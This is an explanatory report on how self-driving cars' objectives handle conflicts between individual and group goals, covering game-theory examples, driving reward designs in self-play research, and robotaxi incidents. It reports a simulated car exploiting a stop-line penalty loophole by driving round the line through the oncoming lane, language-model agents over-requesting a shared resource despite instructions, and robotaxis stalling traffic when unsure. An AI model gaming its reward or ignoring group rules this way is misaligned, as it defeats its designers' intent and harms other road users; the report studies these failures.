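# Writing objectives for many agents when individual and group goals conflict: the case of self-driving cars

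## Individual goals, group goals and side effects

A self-driving car chooses its own speed, lane and route, so its software needs a goal it can compute. An obvious one is to minimize the passenger's travel time. The car would then pick the quickest safe way to drive to the office. This goal is sensible for a single car, and few passengers would object to it.

Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, asked whether a city of self-driving cars would still serve its residents if every car drove perfectly safely, and answered no. On some road networks, cars that each minimise their own passenger's commute leave every passenger with a longer one, an effect called Braess's paradox. This happens without any car malfunctioning, because choices that are reasonable individually can add up to a worse result for the group. A similar problem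 arises on a much smaller scale whenever one driver can save a little time by causing somebody else a larger loss. Researchers who work on multi-agent systems (groups of machines, people or both that act in the same surroundings) therefore have to decide what to write into each agent's goal so that the group also does well, a question that the builder of a lone machine can ignore.

### The basic terms

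An *objective* is the quantity that designers build or train an agent to make as large, or as small, as possible. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the agent receives a numerical score at each step, its *reward*. The objective is then the expected sum of these scores, usually with less weight on later ones. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, give the standard form, which starting from the first step comes to the expected value of

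r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and γ is a discount factor, a number that sets how much less a later reward counts. If a car loses one point for every second on the road and γ is 1, maximizing this sum means minimizing the trip time. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts a second, a second of delay 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as a second of delay now. The sum does not include delays to other people.

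A *group objective* is a single measure of how well all the agents and affected people fare together. Game theorists call this a social welfare function. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses the simplest one, the average of everybody's payoffs.

An *equilibrium* is a situation in which no agent can better meet its own objective by changing only its own behaviour. Formally, uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative sᵢ′, where uᵢ is agent i's payoff, sᵢ is what it does and s₋ᵢ is what all the others do. This definition explains why an equilibrium lasts, but it doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is good for anybody.

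An *externality* is a harm or benefit to someone other than the one who chose the action. When a driver joins a queue, the extra wait she causes for people who arrive after her is an externality, but her own wait is not.

### Two cars at a merge

Car A is on the main road. Car B is at the end of a slip road and has to merge. If A slows down to let B in, A's passenger loses 1 second and B's passenger saves 6. These numbers are invented for illustration.

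| What car A does | A's passenger | B's passenger | The pair together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | loses 1 second | saves 6 seconds | saves 5 seconds |
| Drives on | no change | no change | no change |

Suppose that both cars minimise their own passenger's time. A would lose 1 second by opening the gap, so it drives on, and B cannot open the gap by itself. Neither car can improve its own result alone, so this is an equilibrium, but the pair is 5 seconds worse off than if A had opened the gap. The externality is the 6 seconds that B's passenger fails to save, which don't affect A's decision because A's objective doesn't include B's time.

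A group objective can also favour driving on instead of yielding. If ten cars are close behind A and each must also brake and lose a second, yielding loses 11 seconds in total and saves only 6. A car that minimised the total delay would then drive on. The result depends heavily on which cars belong to the group, and a calculation that includes only the two cars nearest the merge can show a net saving when yielding actually increases the total delay.

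### Common, opposed and mixed interests

How hard it is to move agents to a better outcome depends on how much their interests overlap. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, describe a range from pure common interest, where anything that raises one agent's payoff raises the others', to pure conflict, where one agent's gain is always another's loss. All cases in between involve mixed motives.

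Agents with a common goal have no reason to harm one another, but they can still get in each other's way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports a driving simulation in which two language models, both versions of GPT-3.5, had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. One had been trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right, the other on a convention of pulling over to the left, which the experimenters took from Indian driving rules. Together they failed to clear the path in 31 of 40 runs, while models without the special training failed in only 2 of 40. The experiment is small and the models are old, but it is clear enough that the pair failed because they followed different conventions, even though they had the same goal.

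Two drivers are in pure conflict if they want the same parking space and care about nothing else, because they then have nothing to cooperate on. Dafoe and colleagues think such cases are rare in the real world and almost always involve only two parties, because a third usually gives some pair a reason to join forces. AI research has nonetheless put a great deal of effort into them, and some of its most famous successes are in games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and StarCraft.

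Road users have mixed motives. Two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash and keep the junction clear, but they disagree about who goes first. Gal and Grosz (2022) point out in *Multi-Agent Systems* that an autonomous vehicle and the drivers and pedestrians around it are not a team, because they share no overall destination. This is a problem for designers because the early models of collaboration between machines and people started from a shared overall goal.

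Drivers can also fail to cooperate when they are willing to. Dafoe and colleagues imagine a car that needs to cross several busy lanes. Another car might gladly make room, but only if the first keeps moving across instead of staying in front of it. If the first car has no credible way to promise that, the other may never make room, even though both drivers would have accepted the deal.

### The prisoner's dilemma

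The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of mixed motives. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without a binding agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* labels the payoffs T (temptation) for a player who defects alone, R (reward) for each player when both cooperate, P (punishment) for each when both defect, and S (sucker's payoff) for a player who cooperates alone. The dilemma arises when T > R > P > S.

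A single merge does not have this structure, because only car A has a real choice, and its passenger saves a second by driving on. But most drivers are sometimes on the slip road and sometimes on the main road. We can therefore consider two merges between the same cars, with the roles swapped in the second. Each car decides whether to yield when it is on the main road. The table gives the seconds one car saves over both merges.

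| | The other car yields | The other car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| This car yields | 5 | −1 |
| This car drives on | 6 | 0 |

The four payoffs are T = 6, R = 5, P = 0 and S = −1. Driving on is better by one second, whatever the other car does. Both cars therefore drive on and save nothing, when each could have saved 5 seconds. Each passenger is worse off by his own measure, whereas at the single merge the problem was clear only from comparing B's loss with A's gain.

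The model leaves out a good deal, including repeated encounters and degrees of cooperation. Commuters who meet every morning can repay a favour or a slight, which strangers on a motorway can hardly do. Kwon and colleagues use a version that allows for degrees of cooperation. Each player picks a number between 0 and 1. Player 1's loss is x₁² + (x₂ − 1)², and player 2's loss is the same with the numbers exchanged. Player 1 controls only the x₁² part, which is smallest at 0 whatever player 2 does. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so both pick 0 and each loses 1. If both had picked ½, each would have lost only ½. If both pick 1, each loses 1 again, so full cooperation is as wasteful as none in this version. The same could be true of cars that give way so readily that traffic on a main road stops at every slip road.

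### Side effects

AI safety research has studied a related problem that arises with a single machine. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and many other things in the room, and nobody can list them all.

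They argue that an objective which covers one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to every other aspect. An agent that gives something no weight will sacrifice any amount of it for the smallest gain in something it does value. Car A, for example, drives on to save its passenger 1 second, whether yielding would have saved B's passenger 6 seconds or 6 minutes.

A *negative side effect* is harm that an agent causes while pursuing its objective because the objective does not mention that harm. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for the real goal of avoiding negative externalities, and note that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. Building on this, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define negative side effects as those that impede the future wellbeing or agency of other agents. This narrower definition suits traffic because a moving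 car constantly changes its surroundings, and most of the changes matter to no one.

A penalty for side effects leaves open which baseline to compare the outcome with. Whether car A harmed B by driving on or only declined to help depends on that choice. B's passenger lost 6 seconds compared with a baseline in which A yields, but nothing if the baseline is A's right of way. Amodei and colleagues discuss a comparison with a hypothetical passive agent, but they point out that suddenly stopping is not passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. The same is true of a car at motorway speed. A group objective avoids this particular difficulty because it ranks outcomes by their totals, which doesn't require deciding who harmed whom.

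Some side effects arise only when several agents act at once. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that carry shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot with a large shelf causes no trouble, but several at once block the corridor for the people who work there. Each robot does its own job perfectly, so testing one alone would not reveal the problem. Similarly, a trial with a handful of self-driving cars can miss harm that appears only when there are thousands.

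### Faulty objectives and conflicting objectives

The discussion so far has covered two different failures together. In one, the designer writes the objective badly. For example, a company might reward its car for high average speed, and the car might take a long detour by motorway because it can drive faster there. The car would get an excellent score but deliver its passenger late. Anyone who saw the trip, including the passenger, would agree that the objective needs correcting.

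In the other failure, every objective is well written and every car does exactly what its owner wants, but the objectives conflict. Kwon and colleagues stress that the longer commutes in their opening example follow directly from rational behaviour, not from poor driving or from cars exploiting a loophole in their reward.

Sourbut and colleagues call the first failure a problem of control and the second a problem of cooperation. They illustrate both with two self-driving cars that each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. Each car scores 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront road, but congestion lowers each score by 3 if both choose the autobahn and by 2 if both choose the beachfront road.

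| | Second car: autobahn | Second car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| First car: autobahn | 3 and 3 | 6 and 2 |
| First car: beachfront | 2 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

If a passenger would have preferred the view but the car takes the autobahn, control has failed. Even if the scores match the passengers' wishes exactly, each car scores higher on the autobahn whatever the other does (3 against 2 if the other car takes the autobahn, 6 against 0 if it doesn't), so both take it and the average score is 3. With one car on each road, the average would be 4.

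The loss can be far larger than that. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when each agent has exactly its owner's preferences and responds perfectly to the other, the only equilibrium can waste almost the whole range between the worst and best possible welfare. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 100, 99, 1 and 0, both players defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 99 each by cooperating. The proof shows that such games exist, but we would need measurements to know how often real roads resemble them.

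Amodei and colleagues would be inclined to call car A's indifference to B a fault in the objective, because a designer who asks for a task usually means the task "subject to common-sense constraints". That seems right for some cases, such as a car that holds up an ambulance to save a second, which hardly any passenger would want. It is much less clear that every passenger would give up a second for every stranger on a slip road. One workable test is to show the owner what the car did and ask whether she wants it changed. If she does, the manufacturer can change the objective with her agreement. If she does not, any change makes that trip worse for her, and somebody has to persuade, pay or oblige her to accept it.

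Experiments with language-model agents suggest that changing the agents' instructions only partly resolves conflicts between individual and group goals. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), simulated agents drew on a shared resource, and the system cut allocations when their combined requests exceeded a limit. When requests reached twice the limit, it cut allocations by 75%. The agents saw a report of the allocations and cuts every round but kept requesting too much. Efficiency improved when the experimenters told the agents to put the system's rules ahead of the quality of their own work, or to weigh the two together, but neither instruction reduced requests enough to stop the cuts. These were text-based agents in a simulation, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about cars.

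### Total travel time as a provisional goal

This report measures how well a group of drivers does by total travel time, the sum of everyone's time on the road, until it examines the choice of group objective itself. Kwon and colleagues tried this objective in their traffic model, along with three others: inequality between commutes, total time combined with inequality, and carbon dioxide emissions. Total travel time is easy to add up, as in the merge example. The set of trips must be fixed, because otherwise a city could improve its score by persuading people to stay at home. The measure also counts every second equally, so ten people losing a minute each counts the same as one person losing ten minutes.

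## What a self-driving car is trained to optimise

A car trained only to minimise travel time would run red lights and cut across pavements. Developers therefore add terms to the objective for collisions, comfort, lane position and traffic rules. The car's reward at each step is a weighted sum of all the terms. Harm to other people can affect what the car learns only if it changes one of them.

### The terms of a driving reward

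*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator that a team at Apple built to train driving software. Each simulated car's reward has nine terms, which are a fairly typical set.

| Term | What changes the car's score | Does it mention other road users? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | reaching a waypoint or the destination | no |
| Collision | hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, with a larger penalty at high speed | yes |
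| Road edge | leaving the road | no |
| Comfort | accelerating, braking or jerking too hard | no |
| Lane | following the lane's direction and staying near its centre | indirectly |
| Speed | making forward progress | no |
| Reversing | driving backwards | no |
| Stop line | crossing the line at a red light | indirectly |
| Time | a small penalty for each step, except when the car is stationary | no |

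Only the collision term refers to anyone outside the car. The lane and stop-line terms also protect other people in practice, because a car that keeps to its side of the road and stops at red lights hits fewer of them. But these two penalties are the same on an empty road as on a busy one. No term covers making another driver wait, brake or change lanes.

Some of the other terms help traffic as a by-product. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the speed term made cars better at avoiding gridlock, which makes sense because a car stuck in gridlock loses its own speed reward. The researchers also switched off the time penalty for stationary cars, which made the cars more willing to wait at lights and junctions. In both cases the car's own interest happens to match everyone else's. The interests did not match at the merge in the previous section, and none of the nine terms would give car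 A a reason to let car B in.

The tests that researchers use to compare driving software have a similar gap. The score in nuPlan, a widely used benchmark built from recorded city driving, reflects whether the car is at fault in a collision, stays on the road, drives in the right direction and keeps to speed limits, along with its progress, time to collision and comfort. A car could therefore delay other traffic and still get a full score, provided it made good progress itself.

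### Knox and colleagues' review of published rewards

Even the collision term may be far too weak. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. The review predates the large-scale training in Gigaflow, but its tests still work on newer rewards.

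"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" proposes eight checks for reward functions. Four look for definite faults: rewards for a style of driving instead of its results, scores that rank trips differently than people would, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes a car can learn to exploit. The other four look for warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, coefficients tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

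Thirteen of the 19 publications failed the first check because their reward functions favoured behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. This can speed up learning, but it can also discourage the right action. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

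The second check compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten rewards contained enough information for the comparison, and seven of those gave the car that crashes the higher score, because the points for half a trip outweighed the penalty for the collision.

The third check is to work out how often a car could crash before its expected score fell below that of a parked car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parked car scores 0, a completed 10 km trip scores 100, and a crash halfway scores −100, which is 50 for progress minus a penalty of 150. Driving and parking then have the same expected score when half of all trips end in a crash. At that rate, the car covers 15 km per crash, 10 km on the completed trip and 5 km on the one that crashes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues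 cite a US average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. To put the break-even point there, the penalty would have to be about 8.3 million points instead of 150.

Knox and colleagues estimated how far a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 drives per crash, and none of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Even the strictest would have scored driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards hardly apply, but the other eight also fell short of the teenager's crash rate.

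A realistic crash penalty can stop the car from learning at all. An untrained car crashes constantly, so with a penalty of millions its best policy is to stay parked. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the car improves. That seems sensible, but the developer still has to decide what the proper level is, and few seem to have done so. All eight research groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove in a way they liked.

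Their check for missing outcomes bears most directly on other road users. They say the outcomes a full driving objective measures should include effects on people in other cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and they count nearby residents among those whose interests matter. If the objective leaves out one of these groups, it gives the car no reason to avoid harming them, just as the objective in Amodei and colleagues' example gave the robot no reason to avoid breaking the vase.

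### Self-play in Gigaflow

A car can't learn to drive in traffic without other cars to practise with. Developers can script the other cars or replay recordings of real ones, but scripted cars are crude and recorded cars don't react to what the learning car does. Self-play avoids both problems by using copies of the policy (the program that chooses the car's actions) to drive the other cars during training. At first they all drive almost at random. As the policy improves, the other cars drive better too, and the practice gets harder without anybody designing new exercises.

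Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did this with up to 150 road users in each simulated world and 38,400 worlds running in parallel. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Training used no human driving data.

At the start of each episode, the simulator drew a new set of reward coefficients for every car and gave them to that car's copy of the policy as an input. A car with a high collision coefficient drove cautiously. One with a low stop-line coefficient often ran red lights, and a few cars drove against the traffic. No car could see another's coefficients or destination, so each had to drive without knowing its neighbours' intentions. The developers also had up to 5% of the cars occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. They wanted the policy to drive defensively and stay safe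 without relying on other cars to cooperate.

All the cars use one neural network, which learns from every car's experience, but they do not share a goal. Each car's reward depends only on its own trip, and the network learns to do well for whichever car it is driving at the time. Two cars using the same policy can therefore compete for a gap in traffic.

Self-interested cars still learned a good deal of coordination. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, only those on the right got through. Merging appeared at around five billion steps, though cars in the leftmost lane usually failed, and by 100 billion every car got past the bottleneck reliably. The test recorded whether each car got through, not how long it waited or how much it delayed the others, so we can't judge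 from it whether the merge was efficient.

In the best-known result, the fully trained cars averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents in a long simulation. For this test, the developers reduced the random disturbances, let the cars act more often, and set every car's coefficients to put safety first. Comparing this distance with the 829,000 km for American drivers is not very informative. The American figure omits many minor collisions that police never hear about, and including them would favour the simulated cars. But the simulated cars met only careful copies of themselves, an advantage real drivers don't have. The developers say that they worked entirely in simulation and make no claim about physical roads.

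An objective that barely mentions time can still give a car a reason to run red lights. Because the car discounts later rewards, a long red light reduces the value of everything beyond it. If the light is long enough, running it gives a higher discounted total than waiting, even with a penalty. The developers limited red lights in training to 10 seconds, and report that the cars went on to obey much longer ones in tests. The limit kept the problem from arising in training but did not remove the incentive from the objective.

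### The price of a collision and the price of a delay

A group at the University of Tartu in Estonia has since tried to build a similar system for its own city. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a map with 436 km of the city's lanes. Their paper, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, lists every coefficient, so we can work out what the cars could gain and lose.

A car earns 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches, and waypoints are about 5 seconds apart. If the car hits another vehicle, it loses C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is drawn at random between 0 and 1 by the simulator. It receives a penalty of the same form for hitting the edge of the road, loses up to 1 for crossing a red stop line, and loses up to 0.01 for each tenth of a second in which it accelerates or brakes at more than 3 m/s². The remaining terms are small rewards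 for moving forward, following the lane and staying near its centre.

At C = 1, the most cautious setting, the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s (36 km/h) is 1 × (1 + 0.1 × 10) = 2. This equals the reward for eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. There is no penalty for delaying another driver, however long the delay.

The comfort penalty has the same limitation. Suppose a car pulls out and makes the driver behind brake hard for one second. With the highest comfort coefficient, the driver behind receives ten penalties of 0.01, which add up to 40% of the reward for reaching a waypoint. The car that pulled out loses nothing, unless it also had to accelerate hard. The simulator measures the harm but subtracts it from the score of the car behind, so the penalty doesn't discourage the car that caused it.

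We can also apply the second and third checks from Knox and colleagues to the Tartu reward. A trip of eight waypoints earns 2 in total. With C = 1, a car that crashes halfway at 10 m/s has earned 1 and loses 2, so it scores −1, which is worse than staying parked, as it should be. But driving still scores better on average than parking if more than one trip in three ends safely. At that speed, the break-even point is a crash about every 400 metres. These calculations leave out discounting and the small terms in the reward. The trained cars crashed far less often than this, probably because a competent driver can usually avoid a crash by giving up a small fraction of the reward for one waypoint. The weak penalty would matter more where avoiding a crash means giving up more reward, for example where a car can only be sure of avoiding one by waiting a long time.

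### Which car gives way

Sisask and colleagues then tested whether the cars had learned to follow traffic rules without being rewarded for it. They set the coefficients to their maximum and built 63 situations in which one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached on a side road with a stop line. The two cars would collide if neither changed speed.

There were no collisions, but the car on the side road gave way in only 41% of the tests. In the other 59%, the car with priority stopped for it. Such a split could easily arise by chance, but when the researchers hid the stop lines and repeated every test, only one outcome changed. This suggests that the order wasn't random, and there was no sign that it depended on the stop lines. It evidently depended on something else, perhaps the cars' speeds or positions.

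The results with pedestrians were similar. In 64 situations where a pedestrian stood waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39%. When the researchers made the same pedestrians walk across on a fixed path, the car stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, drove behind the pedestrian in 71%, and drove across in front in 15%. The researchers count the first two as yielding, so by their measure the car yielded to 85% of the walking pedestrians but to fewer than half of the waiting ones. This is what we would expect if the car was trained to avoid colliding with pedestrians but not to reduce how long they wait at the kerb.

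The behaviour at stop signs is also consistent with this. The researchers watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, a driving simulator widely used for testing. In 62% of them, there was nobody to give way to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. Avoiding collisions was therefore an unreliable substitute for the rule, even where safety was at stake.

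### Why avoiding crashes does not establish priority

A collision is the one harm to others that also lowers the score of the car that causes it. Both cars lose points, so both score higher if they avoid it. In a simple version of the junction, each car either goes or waits. A crash takes 2 points from each car, as in the Tartu reward, and waiting takes 0.02 from the car that waits, an invented figure for a short delay.

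| | Main-road car goes | Main-road car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Side-road car goes | −2 and −2 | 0 and −0.02 |
| Side-road car waits | −0.02 and 0 | −0.02 and −0.02 |

The side-road car's score comes first in each pair. If the main-road car goes, the side-road car does better to wait, because it loses 0.02 instead of 2. If the main-road car waits, the side-road car does better to go. The same is true for the main-road car. So there are two stable outcomes in which each car makes a definite choice, and in both, one car goes and the other waits. Neither involves a crash, which explains how cars that care only about themselves can take turns at a junction.

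But the scores don't favour either of these outcomes. A right-of-way rule picks one in advance, and it works because everybody knows which one it picks. Cars trained in self-play also need a shared way of choosing, but they can base it on any visible difference between two cars, as long as all the copies use it in the same way. They need not learn to give priority to the main road, as the traffic code requires, because the reward doesn't include that rule.

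As at the merge, the choice can matter a great deal to drivers queuing behind, but their delay changes neither car's score.

A private convention also fails when the other driver has never learned it. On the CARLA routes, where other software drives the surrounding traffic, a Tartu car sometimes tried to pass a vehicle in front while another was coming towards it. The Tartu car and the oncoming vehicle braked in time, but then neither did anything to resolve the standoff. This was one of two reasons the policy got stuck in 17% of scenarios. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policy relied too heavily on other vehicles cooperating.

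The shared interest in avoiding crashes also does not protect a careful driver from a careless one. During training, the simulator drew each car's C independently, so both cars had a C below 0.1 in only about 1% of pairs, but these pairs accounted for 8% of the collisions. One of the cars had a C below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, compared with about a fifth of pairs expected by chance. When one car had a low C, the other car's C made little difference. The careless car therefore imposes an externality on its neighbours, because they cannot remove the risk by being careful.

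### Driving round the red line

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 84% to a mismatch in how the two simulators treated cars that had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. In the other 16%, the car exploited a loophole in the stop-line term. The simulator penalised crossing a line that spanned only the lanes entering the junction, so the car avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line.

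This is a badly written objective, and everyone involved would agree to correct it. The researchers propose adding a penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. Such a reward may not always lead to the same trick, since Gigaflow's cars committed very few red-light violations under what the Tartu group believes was a very similar penalty. The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and drove worse in most respects, so the difference may have come from the training rather than the reward.

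Right of way is harder to add. The researchers say they have not yet found a general way for a program to determine whether a car yielded at a stop line. A car that slows down may be yielding, turning or reacting to something else. They suggest combining self-play with examples of human driving, so that the car learns to yield without anyone having to define yielding.

### Adding human driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple reward: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. On its own, this reward allows driving that no human would expect, such as reaching the destination in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. This might be quite safe if all the other cars were copies with the same habits.

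The method has two stages. First, the researchers train a separate program, the anchor, to imitate a small sample of human driving. Then they train the car by self-play, with a penalty whenever its choices differ from those the anchor would make in the same situation. In their notation, training minimises

L = L_PPO + λ · E[D_KL(τ ‖ π)]

L_PPO is the usual loss for learning from rewards, π is the car's policy, and τ is the anchor. D_KL measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's, E is the average over the situations the car encounters, and λ, set to 0.075, is the weight of the penalty. The anchor drives poorly by itself, so the car must also learn from its own experience.

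The tests used 10,000 recorded scenes kept out of training. The car drove itself, and every other road user repeated its recorded movements. SMART, a system that learns mainly by imitating recorded driving, was tested for comparison.

| Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
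| Imitation, 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation, 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds and made the remaining ones less severe. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, a level at which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The number of these severe collisions fell from about 50 to one. However, the car left the road more than twice as often.

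The cars also slowed down, taking an average of 64 steps (6.4 seconds) to finish instead of 38 (3.8 seconds). This is a large loss by the car's own measure, because with the researchers' discount of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. Videos show the cars keeping a greater distance, cutting in less and yielding at junctions. This is encouraging because the reward terms leave out these behaviours, but the researchers judged them by watching and did not count them.

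Their main test could not have measured the benefit to other drivers, because recorded drivers follow the same path at the same speed whether the car yields or pushes in. The researchers also ran tests with simple simulated drivers that do react, but they reported collisions and completed trips, not delays. In the 200 scenes with the most interaction, the at-fault collision rate was 2.1–2.8% even with human data. Some of those collisions were practically unavoidable because a recorded car cut in abruptly.

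Other researchers disagree about whether self-play should use human data. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and uses a much larger model of human driving as its anchor. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that imitation stops self-play from exploring beyond the recorded demonstrations. *SHRED* (2026) also uses no human data, and trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, with different rewards for each. *TerraZero*'s objection has some force if the aim is to drive better than people do, but less if the aim is to share a junction with them, because a convention that nobody else follows is of little use there.

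Human data is probably the better source for learning right of way at present, because nobody has written a satisfactory reward for it. But Cornelisse and colleagues did not repeat the Tartu junction tests, so we do not know how much human data would raise the 41%. The data would also need to come from roads with the same right-of-way rules. Their recordings are from American roads, while Tartu has residential junctions where drivers give way to traffic from the right.

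An anchor also copies the limits of human courtesy. The car yields where the drivers in the recordings would have yielded, but its reward still doesn't count other people's delays, unlike the reward in methods that score a car partly on how other drivers fare. Where human drivers habitually ignore a harm they cause others, the car learns to ignore it too. Each recording lasts nine seconds, which is long enough to show a driver letting someone in but too short to show how she chose her route across the city.

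## What robotaxis have done to other road users

The cars in the previous section drove only in simulation. Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, already carry passengers on public roads, so police officers, fire crews and regulators have seen how they affect the people around them. Most of the record concerns Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

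We could calculate what the Tartu cars gained by delaying somebody, but we can't do the same for robotaxis because the companies don't publish their full objectives. Our evidence about the causes of incidents comes from filings, recalls and company statements. Some incidents happened because the car was too cautious, and others because its software failed to interpret the scene correctly. Hurry plausibly caused a few more, but this is hard to confirm from outside the companies.

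### Stopping when unsure

A car that can't tell whether it is safe to continue can stop and wait. This protects its passenger and anyone in front of it, but it may block everyone behind it.

The best-documented case happened on 20 December 2025, when a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said the cars wait for an answer, which usually comes promptly. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their normal volume and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

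Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the area affected by the power failure and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, totaling at least 53 hours. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the company also said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark traffic signals. But emergency workers had to move two cars themselves, and dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved. One of those calls was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly paper.

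Each request for confirmation was sensible on its own. But all the cars relied on the same remote workers, so every request lengthened the wait for other cars, and every waiting car could hold up the traffic behind it. As with the warehouse robots, a test of one car at one dark junction would probably not have revealed the problem. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to notify its cars that a whole area has lost power, so they send fewer requests.

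Hard braking is another cautious action that can harm the people behind. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated the robotaxi company Cruise after complaints about inappropriate hard braking and several rear-end collisions. It closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise recalled and corrected its software. The California State Assembly paper also cites a finding that 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. This doesn't prove that the cars braked too readily, because human drivers often follow too closely.

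### Misreading the scene

In a July 2026 letter to every developer of driverless cars, the head of NHTSA described "a clear pattern" of the cars interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The regulator called these failures a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

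The letter gives no count of incidents or rate per mile, so we can't use it to compare robotaxis with human drivers, who also get in the way of ambulances. Leong (2026) reports in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* that emergency-service leaders in San Francisco and Austin told regulators that driverless fleets' performance seemed to be "backsliding". That is worrying, but the fleets were also growing quickly, so crews would have met more robotaxis even if each car drove as well as before.

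In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway sections closed for roadworks at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that when Waymo recalled the cars, NHTSA said the software could fail to detect the closure signs in some situations, and in others could put avoiding another hazard ahead of staying out of the closed section. The second problem may be a fault in how the software weighs one danger against another, which better cameras would not correct.

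Waymo paused its freeway service in May, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone near Burlingame, California. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides in every market where it offered them, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said the recent construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions.

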